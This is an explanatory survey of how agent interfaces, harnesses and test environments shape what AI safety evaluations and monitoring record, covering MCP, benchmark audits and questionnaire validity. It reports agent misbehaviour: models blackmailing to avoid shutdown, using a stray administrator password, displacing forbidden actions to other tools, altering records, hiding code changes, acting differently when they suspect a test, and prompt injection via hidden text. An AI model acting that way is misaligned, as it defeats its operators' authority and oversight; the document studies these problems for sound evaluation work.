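# How agent-friendly environments change what AI safety evaluations and oversight measure

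## What an agent-friendly environment is

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps by calling tools and reading their results. An agent-friendly environment has interfaces, permissions and documentation built or adapted for such agents. For example, a shop becomes slightly more agent-friendly when it adds a cancel-order function that software can call, alongside the button its customers click. These environments matter to AI safety because researchers test agents, and companies supervise them, through these interfaces. The interface determines much of what an agent can do, what it has reason to believe about its situation and what its overseers see, so it also affects how much bad behaviour a test or monitor records.

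### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and runs its loop of actions. The harness sends the model a user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next call. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending.

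The harness also affects what information the model has. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding agent whose harness discarded edits containing syntax errors and shortened every result older than the last five to a single line. The model chose its next step from that shortened history. The same model can behave differently in a different harness, so a test score measures the model and harness together.

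Many harnesses run their tools in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the effects of an agent's actions. If the isolation holds, an agent that deletes every file in the sandbox destroys only a disposable copy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two things testers can examine after a run: the transcript, which is the full record of calls and replies, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

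### One task, three interfaces

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel order 4417, a jacket that has not yet shipped.

On a website made for people, the harness drives a browser. At each step it gives the model a screenshot, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, or both, and the model replies with a click or some typing. The agent has to find the account menu, the list of orders, the right row and the right button. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works badly. A screenshot omits the contents of collapsed menus. The full element tree omits little, but it can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for). At that size, the paper estimates, a single 20-step task with GPT-4.1 would cost roughly $40. The browser is also logged in as the customer, so the agent can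 change the delivery address, buy a second jacket or read whatever the site shows about payment cards. It also encounters everything the shop wrote for people, such as a warning that the discount will lapse.

A shell is a text window for typing commands to a computer. Shops don't give customers one, but an agent working for a shop's staff might have one, and could then cancel an order with a one-line command to the order database. Changing the order number in that command would cancel another customer's order, and a short loop would cancel every order. The agent can also open configuration files and find passwords in them. The shell doesn't show the website's warnings or confirmation page. Lù and colleagues raise a similar worry that an agent calling a website's internal programming interfaces directly with a high-privilege key can skip password prompts and two-factor authentication.

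The third route is a typed tool offered over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Software uses MCP to describe its tools and data to agents, and the program that offers the tools is called a server. Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the harness first requests a list of tools from the server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, a schema of its arguments and their types, and optional annotations, some of them about safety. The shop's server might list `cancel_order`, with one required argument, `order_id`, of type string. The model then requests a call such as `{"name":"cancel_order","arguments":{"order_id":"4417"}}`, the harness forwards it, and the server returns either confirmation that the order is cancelled or the reason it is not.

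An agent with only this tool can only cancel orders. The schema checks only that the order number is a string, so the agent could cancel a stranger's order unless the developer also made the server check who owns it. The tool also can't handle requests the developer did not foresee. If order 4417 contains a jacket and a hat, and the customer wants to cancel only the jacket, the agent must cancel both or report that it cannot help. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model picks among tools by reading their descriptions, so the quality of a description can affect what the agent does.

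### The case for building for agents

Yang and colleagues argued early on that language models are a new kind of user and need software fitted to their particular weaknesses, much as programmers need code editors. They built an interface with a few simple commands: a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, a search that returned at most 50 hits, and an editor that checked syntax before accepting a change. They tested the model GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects in which a fix counts if the project's own tests then pass. The model solved 18.0% of the tasks with this interface, 11.0% with a plain Linux shell and a worked demonstration, and 7.33% with the shell and no demonstration.

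The model was the same throughout, so the gap came from the interface. Some tools lowered the score. An agent with a search tool copied from text editors made for people, which showed one hit at a time, scored 12.0%, while an agent with no search tool scored 15.7%. The score fell because the model tended to step through every hit until it had used up its budget.

The same team later released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the shell. Its documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks filtered by people, and explains that with more capable models much of the special interface "is not needed at all". The task sets differ, so this score is not directly comparable with the earlier 18%, but the performance argument for special interfaces has weakened a good deal, at least in coding. The argument from control is unchanged, because a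 shell gives a stronger model the same access and the model can do more with it.

Lù and colleagues proposed an agentic web interface, a standard way for agents to navigate sites, separate from the pages that people see. It would give agents the information they need for a task without the clutter of the element tree, and it would offer the same high-level actions on every site. MCP does not guarantee that different sites will offer the same actions. Lù and colleagues note that, to fetch a file, one MCP server for the code-hosting service GitHub takes an owner and a repository name, while the server for GitLab, another such service, takes a project number.

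Lù and colleagues also claim safety benefits. A site could allow agents fewer actions than human users. Access lists could hide card details from agents, and the site could require the user's explicit confirmation before an agent deletes an account. Users could pause a run and redirect it. The interface should also defend against malicious agents and content. Lù and colleagues deliberately built no prototype, so they argue for these benefits from the design alone, and most of the benefits depend on a developer knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further, treating interfaces like SWE-agent's as a stopgap until developers redesign software itself for machines to call.

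Within months, Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025) introduced a working version for websites, called VOIX, in *Building the Web for Agents*. The developer adds two kinds of tag to a page: tool tags, which declare the actions an agent may take, and context tags, which declare the facts it may read. The agent receives nothing else from the page, and the site has no access to the user's conversation with the agent. Sixteen developers built six applications with VOIX in three days. On eleven tasks in three of those applications, VOIX took between 1 and 14 seconds, while two agents working through the ordinary pages took between 4 seconds and 21 minutes and failed three times. The team did not test whether agents behaved more safely with VOIX, and they warn that declared tools can stop matching the visible page as a site changes.

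Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026), in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, measured whether agents got things right. They built two copies of a mock shop with the same products, prices and stock. In the agent-ready copy they labelled the controls explicitly, put the product data in machine-readable files and added dated evidence for the shop's claims. Three models tried five tasks ten times on each copy, 300 runs in all:

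| Result | Ordinary shop (150 runs) | Agent-ready shop (150 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 74 | 134 |
| Partial success | 43 | 3 |
| Failure | 33 | 13 |

Forty-six of the sixty extra successes came from two tasks, extracting product details and comparing products. The gains on two other tasks were small enough to be due to chance. The agent-ready copy also contained clearer product information, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from formatting and how much from content. Still, it shows that changing only the website can more than halve the failures a test records.

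### How far adoption has gone

By late 2026 MCP had spread very quickly, but few public websites were agent-ready. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counts 64,935 servers in the official registry in mid-November 2026, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier. It also reports more than 650 million downloads of the Python and TypeScript development kits in 30 days, compared with a monthly figure of 97 million in Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* (December 2025). Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same packages repeatedly. Tool calls are better evidence, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August.

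It is less clear how many of the servers anyone uses. Tounoussi and colleagues found 78,302 candidate server projects in data they froze in June 2026, but only 9,200 entries in which public projects had configured a server. Their search included some false positives and could not cover private projects, and a configured server may not be used.

In April 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, after filtering out categories such as ad servers (Jesus and Morrison, *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*). Only 3.9% of sites served a page as plain Markdown text when an agent asked for it. Fewer than 15 sites published either of two newer kinds of file, one describing a site's MCP server and the other listing its programming interfaces. Browser makers have started on a shared mechanism, a proposed standard called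 WebMCP. It lets a site register tools with the browser, in JavaScript or by annotating ordinary forms, and request a confirmation dialogue before a sensitive step such as a purchase (Chrome for Developers, 2026). In October 2026 it was still in an origin trial, a public experiment that site owners sign up for. Most agents that act on the public web therefore still work through pages made for people.

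### Environments for use and environments for testing

An interface built for deployment lets people get things done on live accounts. A test environment is built to measure something, so it needs a defined task, a restorable starting state and a grading rule. Elnaffar and Rashidi restarted their shop's server and created a new browser profile for every run, and limited each run to thirty steps. Most tests use curated environments like this, with chosen tools, clean data and a clear task. Deployed agents also work in messy environments, with stray credentials, unclear instructions, faulty tools, other people and conditions that change during the job.

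However, testers and deployers increasingly use the same parts. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope when MCP servers change, is based on a study of deployed servers, including 1,869 found on a single hosting platform. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) describes another benchmark, MCP-Universe, that runs agents against real-world servers. Testers and deployers can also share a harness. SWE-bench runs every model on its "Bash Only" leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models, and any developer can run the same program on a laptop, with or without a sandbox. Shared parts raise a test's fidelity, meaning how closely its workings match those of real systems, but they do not add the mess of real deployments, and they do not by themselves make it hard for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

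### Misalignment, mistakes, misuse and hijacking

A wrongly cancelled order can come about in several ways, and only one of them is misaligned behaviour.

The agent may make a mistake, such as typing 4471 for 4417. Some of the failures that remained on Elnaffar and Rashidi's agent-ready site were also mistakes, in which the agent overlooked a requirement that the page stated clearly. In misuse, by contrast, the agent does what its user asks and the user means harm. For example, someone with access to a former partner's account might tell an agent to cancel every order in it.

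In a hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. For instance, a product review might contain invisible text telling agents to cancel the order and buy elsewhere. Helpful documentation can look much like this. Jesus and Morrison mention that every web page of Cloudflare's developer documentation contains a hidden note telling AI agents to stop and fetch the Markdown version. The note is harmless, but an attacker would hide instructions in the same way.

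Misaligned behaviour is action that goes against what users, operators or developers intended or authorised, when none of these other explanations holds. For example, the shop has told its support agent to leave shipped orders to human staff, but the agent comes across an administrator's password in a log file and uses it to cancel a shipped order because that closes the customer's complaint.

All of these cases look alike in the order database. To tell them apart, evaluators need the agent's instructions, the text it read while working, and some evidence of what it was trying to do. The distinction also limits what the work on agent-friendly design can show so far. Elnaffar and Rashidi measured mistakes, not misalignment. Lù and colleagues didn't measure misalignment either, and the safeguards they propose restrict harmful actions whatever their cause.

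Two questions remain open. The first is whether an agent-friendly environment reduces misbehaviour or only hides a tendency towards it. An agent that has only the cancel-order tool may never touch a stranger's order, but it might if it had a shell. The second is whether an agent that behaves well in a curated test will also behave well in a messy setting, where nobody picked the tools or cleaned the data.

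## How an environment can prevent, hide or displace misbehaviour

The result of an agent test is usually a rate, such as the percentage of runs in which the agent did something forbidden. A run counts towards that rate only if the agent has a chance to misbehave, the agent takes it, and a log or a grader detects the misbehaviour. The environment affects all three conditions. A low rate can come from a well-behaved model, an environment that offers few chances to misbehave, or a log that misses misbehaviour.

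### The recorded rate as a product

For one kind of forbidden action in one environment:

recorded rate = opportunity rate × attempt rate × recording rate

The opportunity rate, O(e), is the share of runs in environment e in which the action is possible at some point. The attempt rate, A(e), is the share of those runs in which the agent attempts the action, and the recording rate, D(e), is the share of those attempts that the log or grader catches. The share of all runs with a recorded attempt is then R(e) = O(e) × A(e) × D(e). If there are no false records of attempts, this follows from the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so it holds for any model. People disagree about how much the attempt rate changes with the environment.

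Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut, such as using a stray administrator password, in 20% of the runs where one is available. If a curated test makes one available in 5% of runs, the agent gets 50 chances in 1,000 runs and takes 10 of them, so the measured misbehaviour rate is 1%. In a messy workplace where half of all runs offer a shortcut, the same agent with the same tendency gets 500 chances and takes 100, a rate of 10%.

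If an evaluator knows that a model had a chance to misbehave in 5% of test runs and did so in 1%, they can calculate that it took 20% of its chances. But this rate may not apply in the workplace if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. If it takes only 4% of its chances in the test, the recorded rate is 0.2%, and the same calculation gives 4%, even though the model still takes 20% of its chances in the workplace. The rate recorded in the workplace can also be too low. If the logs there catch 60% of attempts, the company sees a rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%.

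| Environment | Opportunity rate | Attempt rate | Recording rate | Recorded | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated test | 5% | 20% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Curated test, model suspects a test | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Messy workplace | 50% | 20% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Messy workplace, incomplete logs | 50% | 20% | 60% | 6% | 10% |

Small tests can also miss rare shortcuts. If an agent takes shortcuts in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs will record none about 37% of the time.

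The table simplifies real cases. An agent that searches a file system for passwords creates some of its own opportunities, so the opportunity rate depends partly on the model. An agent may also do no harm because it can't get anything done. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested office agents with a series of requests that starts harmless and becomes harmful. In one harness, GPT-5.3 made the harmful change in 3.8% of cases, but it also did less of the harmless work. They conclude that a low rate of unsafe outcomes means little unless testers also report how well the agent does ordinary tasks. Their benchmark measures obedience to harmful requests, not misaligned behaviour, but the point applies to both.

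How much misbehaviour is recorded depends on what the log includes. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports that in most of the configurations it examined, agents broke rules mainly by accessing off-limits files and other resources, and less by calling obviously inappropriate tools. A log that recorded only tool names would miss many of the access violations.

### Three explanations for a lower rate

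Suppose the shop from the earlier example removes its agent's shell and leaves only the cancel-order tool, with a check on who owns the order. In tests, the agent's rate of cancelling strangers' orders falls to zero.

If the shop deploys the agent with the same restriction, the restriction prevents misbehaviour and actually reduces harm. The model's tendencies are unchanged, though, and would show again if a developer later restored its shell access. For a customer, this is as good as a better model while the restriction lasts.

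If the testers used the restricted agent but the shop's staff run it with a shell, the test has hidden the agent's tendency to misbehave. The finding of zero misbehaviour is accurate for the test conditions but doesn't apply to how the shop uses the agent.

Displacement is harder to spot. In this case the shop does deploy the restriction, but the agent achieves a similar result another way. Because it can't cancel a shipped order to close a complaint, it issues a forbidden refund through the payments tool. Suppose that before the restriction, 10% of runs included a forbidden cancellation and 1% included a forbidden refund, with no run including both. Afterwards the figures are 0% and 7%. A test that counts only cancellations would find no misbehaviour, although the total has only fallen from 11% to 7% of runs.

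*From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared tool-using agents across harnesses and found that changing the harness often changed the type of failure instead of making every type more or less common. Those failures include plain mistakes, so the result makes it plausible, but does not show, that changing the environment can displace misaligned behaviour.

An experiment could test whether a restriction prevents, hides or displaces misbehaviour by running the same models on the same tasks with the restriction on and off, both in a test and in real use, and counting every route the models take to the forbidden outcome. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a similar minimum for comparing agents, which is to run two models in each of two harnesses while holding the task order, execution environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules constant.

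If the restriction prevents harm, it reduces total misbehaviour in real use as well as in the test. If it displaces harm, misbehaviour falls on the blocked route and rises on others. If it hides harm, the agent misbehaves less in the restricted test than in the unrestricted setting where the company actually runs it. It is also worth comparing the agent's behaviour in an unrestricted test with its behaviour in unrestricted real use. If a gap remains after evaluators allow for differences in opportunity and recording, the model itself behaves differently in the two settings.

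Real use without the restriction is the hardest condition to study because it exposes real customers to the harm. A company could instead replay real tasks in a copy of its systems, which would be less realistic, or compare offices that already give their agents different permissions, though the offices probably also do different work. An experiment that removes one tool from a simulated workplace covers only the test conditions in the grid.

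### What a test score can mean

Educational testers worked on the same problem decades earlier. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of some property, called the construct. The 1% above is a good measure of how often the agent takes shortcuts in that test, but reading it as a measure of how the model behaves at work requires further evidence.

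Messick described two main threats to a test's validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the property, as when a test of trustworthiness contains hardly any temptations. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the property affects the scores. It can make a test too hard, as when a weak reader fails a test of subject knowledge, or too easy, as when stray clues in the format give away the answer. Clues that a model is being tested are also a source of construct-irrelevant variance, because the model can score well by spotting the test. Confusing instructions lower a pupil's exam score, but they can make an agent look safer, because an agent that can't work its tools does no damage.

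Messick also listed six aspects of validity, and each raises a question about the password test:

- **Content:** do the tasks cover the kinds of shortcut that matter?
- **Substantive:** did the agent notice the password and decline to use it, or did it never open the file?
- **Structural:** does the scoring fit the property, or can ten trivial violations outweigh one grave one?
- **Generalizability:** do the results hold across other tasks, settings and occasions?
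- **External:** do the scores relate as expected to other measures and to conduct outside the test?
- **Consequential:** what happens when people act on the scores, and does any harm come from flaws in the test?

Generalizability and external evidence bear most directly on transfer, which is whether a result found in one environment holds in another. Making a test look like real work doesn't establish transfer. In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (1992), Messick treated a test's "authenticity" as a promise that nothing important is missing and its "directness" as a promise that nothing irrelevant intrudes, but someone still has to check that the test fulfils both promises.

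*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies this tradition to agent benchmarks but multiplies different quantities. Total validity is at most V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where V₁ is the quality of the tasks, V₂ the quality of the simulated users and surroundings, and V₃ the quality of the judging. If those stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% is left. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem. The "share of valid signal" is much harder to determine than the share of runs with an opportunity to misbehave, because an evaluator can count those runs.

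### The case against questionnaires

Many safety tests question the model without giving it a task to carry out. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines tests that describe a hypothetical situation in a few lines, ask the model what it would do or which action is right, and score the answer. In one item, the model is a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and following the parents' instructions. In the product, a questionnaire sets the opportunity and recording rates to 100% and replaces the attempt rate with a stated choice.

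That substitution depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model's answers generalise to what it does inside a harness, which the paper calls scaffold-generalization ("scaffold" means harness). The second is that its behaviour generalises across the real situations it will meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first and give four reasons to doubt it.

Questionnaires give a model different inputs from those a real agent receives. In one example, the model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it has the access to copy itself, and must answer whether it will. A real agent would see a stream of lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a new version, and would have to work out its situation for itself. The outputs also differ, since most questionnaires offer a few ready-made options, while an agent builds long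 sequences out of small actions that may each look harmless. An agent also gets feedback and adjusts over many steps. The harness changes how the model processes the situation too, by prompting it to plan and giving it a memory.

The paper gives evidence that these differences matter in practice. Models often change their answers after a trivial rewording, which makes the measure unreliable and therefore invalid. Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. In the simulated company in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models from all the leading providers used blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of runs.

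A model's questionnaire answers might match its conduct if it treats the described situation as real, so that the same internal states drive both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young respond that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, and that sensitivity to wording already shows those states shifting. The answers might also match if the model is predicting its own behaviour, but then it would have to know how it acts in harnesses it has never run in and report this honestly. Its original training text contains no record of its own conduct, and both flattery and deception can distort the report. People are not good at predicting their own behaviour either. In one study the paper cites, answers to trolley-style dilemmas did not predict what people did in a real-life version.

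Work on models' preferences gives the argument some support. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of the rest. Yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour, so consistent answers are not necessarily valid. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models showed more concern for others and for the environment when researchers elicited their preferences directly than when the models played strategic games.

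### How much carries over from answers to actions

The best response is to measure how well questionnaire results carry over to agents, and some measurements support using questionnaires. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the harnesses, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents, changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question among workers and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options before the question reached the workers. Switching the format alone, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points.

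So adding a harness doesn't necessarily make a model's answers worthless. But Gringras's models were still answering questions, without the real tools, long tasks and cluttered inputs that make up most of what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young worry about. The averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the splitting harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

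Some apparent gaps between words and actions come from poor measurement. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a program searched two models' free text for their decisions, and the models seemed to act against those decisions in 26.4% and 22.0% of cases. The program had been picking up options that the models mentioned and then rejected. When the models put their decisions in an explicit tag, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. This is good evidence that agents carry out decisions they have just announced, but it may not apply to questionnaire answers, which are about situations the model isn't in.

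Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend their argument to safety training, which also relies mostly on short text exchanges, and doubt that it will carry over to agents. A training experiment offers a stronger reply to their argument. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than a model given the same amount of training on 44 of 53 separately built tests, and the improvement was significant on 30. It did significantly worse on 3. One of the improved tests measures deceptive tool use, which the new training had not explicitly covered.

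*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog notes the progress on the original blackmail tests and describes four other failures in simulated workplaces, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a code change.

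Some of what models learn in conversation clearly carries over to their behaviour as agents, so the most pessimistic reading of the questionnaire argument is wrong. A questionnaire may well show that one training method works better than another, but it can't show how often a model would attempt misbehaviour in a particular workplace. A company needs to know that rate when deciding whether to give an agent company passwords.

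Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and do not rule out that questionnaires could be valid. They suggest testing an assessment on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way, to check that it detects them across many harnesses and situations.

### Does safety belong to the model or the system?

The same disagreement appears in a broader dispute about whether safety is a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies how and where people will use the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which reads like any other email. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too. They conclude that defences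 against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places such as spam filters. Their essay is primarily about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to other failures. An agent that uses a stray password against the shop's instructions often has enough context to recognise that it shouldn't.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

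Researchers who test agents have mostly moved towards the system view. Bisconti and colleagues describe an agent as a triple, S = (M, H, E), of model, harness and environment, and treat safety as a property of the whole. For example, a model can't corrupt files if it has no way to write to them. *HarnessRisk* (2026) compared 14 combinations of model and harness and found that the safety ranking of models can change substantially from one harness to another, so a claim that one model is safer than another may need to specify the harness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it.

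There is also evidence that models have stable tendencies of their own. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on all the others except self-preservation. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a much weaker pattern across OpenAI's models, where the average correlation between alignment tests was only 0.107 and the largest shared component explained 28.2% of the variation. This may be partly because their tests came from many different sources. If so, the single factor in *Pressure Reveals Character* could partly result from using one method throughout.

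Studies differ on whether the model or the harness affects outcomes more. On medical tasks, *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes 57.5% of the variation in outcomes to the model and 12.4% to the harness, but it measures task success, not safety. It also cites a coding study in which the harness mattered several times more than the model. Such shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers compared.

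Psychologists had a similar argument about people. Situationists held that circumstances predict conduct better than character does. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) recounts experiments they cited, in which people became more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics questioned the experiments or revised the idea of a trait to allow for circumstances. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes the compromise as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where behaviour (Y) is the sum of a stable level (τ), a response to the situation (s(X)) and noise (ε).

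Separating harm from attempts resolves much of the dispute over AI. Harm is a property of the whole system, since it depends on what the agent can reach. The way a model's attempt rate changes between environments is largely a property of the model, even when the changes are large. Similarly, a clerk who steals only when the cameras are off has a stable trait, but an auditor who visits while they are on will miss it.

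How much current models' attempt rates change between environments is still an empirical question, and the answer determines how much testing is enough. If the rates barely change, a developer can measure them once and then count the opportunities for misbehaviour in each new deployment environment. If they change a lot, each combination of model and harness needs its own test, as Gringras recommends, and the test has to resemble the deployment environment in the ways that affect the model's behaviour.

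## Audits and surveys of agent safety benchmarks

Few published tests closely resemble the systems in which companies use agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that measure how safely agents behave. It records how realistic each environment is, which tools the agent gets, where the pressure to misbehave comes from and how the scoring works.

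### What the 40 benchmarks test

Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks are "sandboxed" in the survey's sense, meaning the agent calls real or imitation tools inside an isolated test program. Four are "containerised", meaning the agent uses real software, such as a command line, inside a disposable copy of a computer. One is live, and in the last a language model generates the tools' replies. Twenty-six of the 40 give the agent only a fixed set of tools.

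Even these counts probably overstate the realism. The one benchmark the survey counts as live is *WASP*, a test of web agents, but Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report running it on their own copies of GitLab and Reddit, cut off from real users. The survey also counts *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents that handle email, travel and banking, as containerised, but its inbox and calendar are data objects in a Python program, with no real mail software behind them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks are close to the boundaries between categories and have released their codings so that others can check them.

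Most benchmarks in the corpus don't test for misaligned behaviour. In 13, the danger comes from malicious content in the agent's surroundings, and in four the user asks for something harmful, so these 17 measure hijacking and misuse. Nine more study groups of agents. Eight put the agent under pressure to break a rule, for example by giving it a performance target. Only six test for the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. All six are sandboxed and five don't report how well the agent does useful work, so the tests aimed most directly at misalignment are among the least realistic.

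Li and colleagues also found that nobody had validated these benchmarks against data on real incidents. In Messick's terms, the external evidence is missing.

### Whether benchmarks agree about which models are safe

A benchmark that gets the absolute rate wrong could still rank models correctly, which would be enough for a company choosing between them. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, while AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether instructions planted in data can hijack agents. ODCV-Bench gives agents a performance target that they can reach by breaking ethical, legal or safety constraints, so it is the closest of the four to a test of misalignment.

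They measured agreement with Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models from safest to least safe, and each model's ranks are then added up. If the benchmarks agree, the safest model collects a very low total and the least safe a very high one. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. (Tied scores need a small correction.) W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same total. Eleven models had results on all four benchmarks, so the totals could run from 4 to 44, with an average of 24.

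The result was W = 0.10 (p = 0.94), meaning that random rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance. This is no evidence that the benchmarks agree, but with only eleven models, it doesn't prove that they are unrelated.

The survey also likely errs in giving Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo, because other tests report much lower rates. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a widely used version of the benchmark, reports 8.5% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports between 0% and 2.2% for six newer models facing AgentDojo's fixed attacks once each.

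The attack success column may be inverted. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus the "security" score. In the original design by Debenedetti and colleagues, however, the security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met, so subtracting it from one gives the share of attacks that failed. The Inspect Evals documentation defines the score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but labels it, in brackets, the attack success rate. Li and colleagues defend the 100% figures as genuine, arguing that very capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones, and that the pattern held across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but an inverted score would also be consistent across workplaces.

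The headline claim that the rankings agree no better than random ones would depends on the doubtful AgentDojo column. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing an average rank, gives 0.19 with the column as printed and 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01) with it reversed. Much of the added agreement comes from one model, Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the eleven on every benchmark with the column reversed. InjecAgent adds very little either way, because ten of the eleven models tied at zero.

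Some reversals don't depend on AgentDojo at all:

| Model | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | InjecAgent (planted instructions) | ODCV-Bench (broken constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 42% | 16% |

Llama 4 Maverick was by far the easiest model to hijack on InjecAgent, but it had the second-lowest rate of constraint violations on ODCV-Bench, after Claude Opus 4.6. A company could therefore choose or reject Maverick depending on which benchmark it used.

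The two benchmarks measure different risks, and a model can be easy to deceive without being ruthless, so the environments should not be blamed for this reversal in rankings. Rankings can also reverse within a single benchmark. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which pits attacking models against defending ones, attackers extracted a secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 attempts and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3 of 60. When the attackers used forged authority instead, Gemini gave way in 26 of 60 attempts and Opus in none.

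Model rankings are more consistent when the risk stays the same. Li and colleagues compared the rankings from AgentDojo's banking, travel, Slack and office settings and found correlations between 0.76 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The result doesn't depend on whether higher scores mean safer or less safe behavior. These correlations suggest that changing the subject matter has little effect on a model's rank when the attack and harness stay the same.

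### Whether realistic environments show more unsafe behaviour

The survey also makes the stronger claim that more realistic benchmarks "consistently report higher unsafe rates" than less realistic ones testing similar risks. If this were true, most of the 40 benchmarks would make agents look safer than they are. The main evidence is that ToolEmu (2023) reports a failure rate of 23.9%, while OpenAgentSafety reports unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of cases. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to show how much the two benchmarks differ in ways other than realism.

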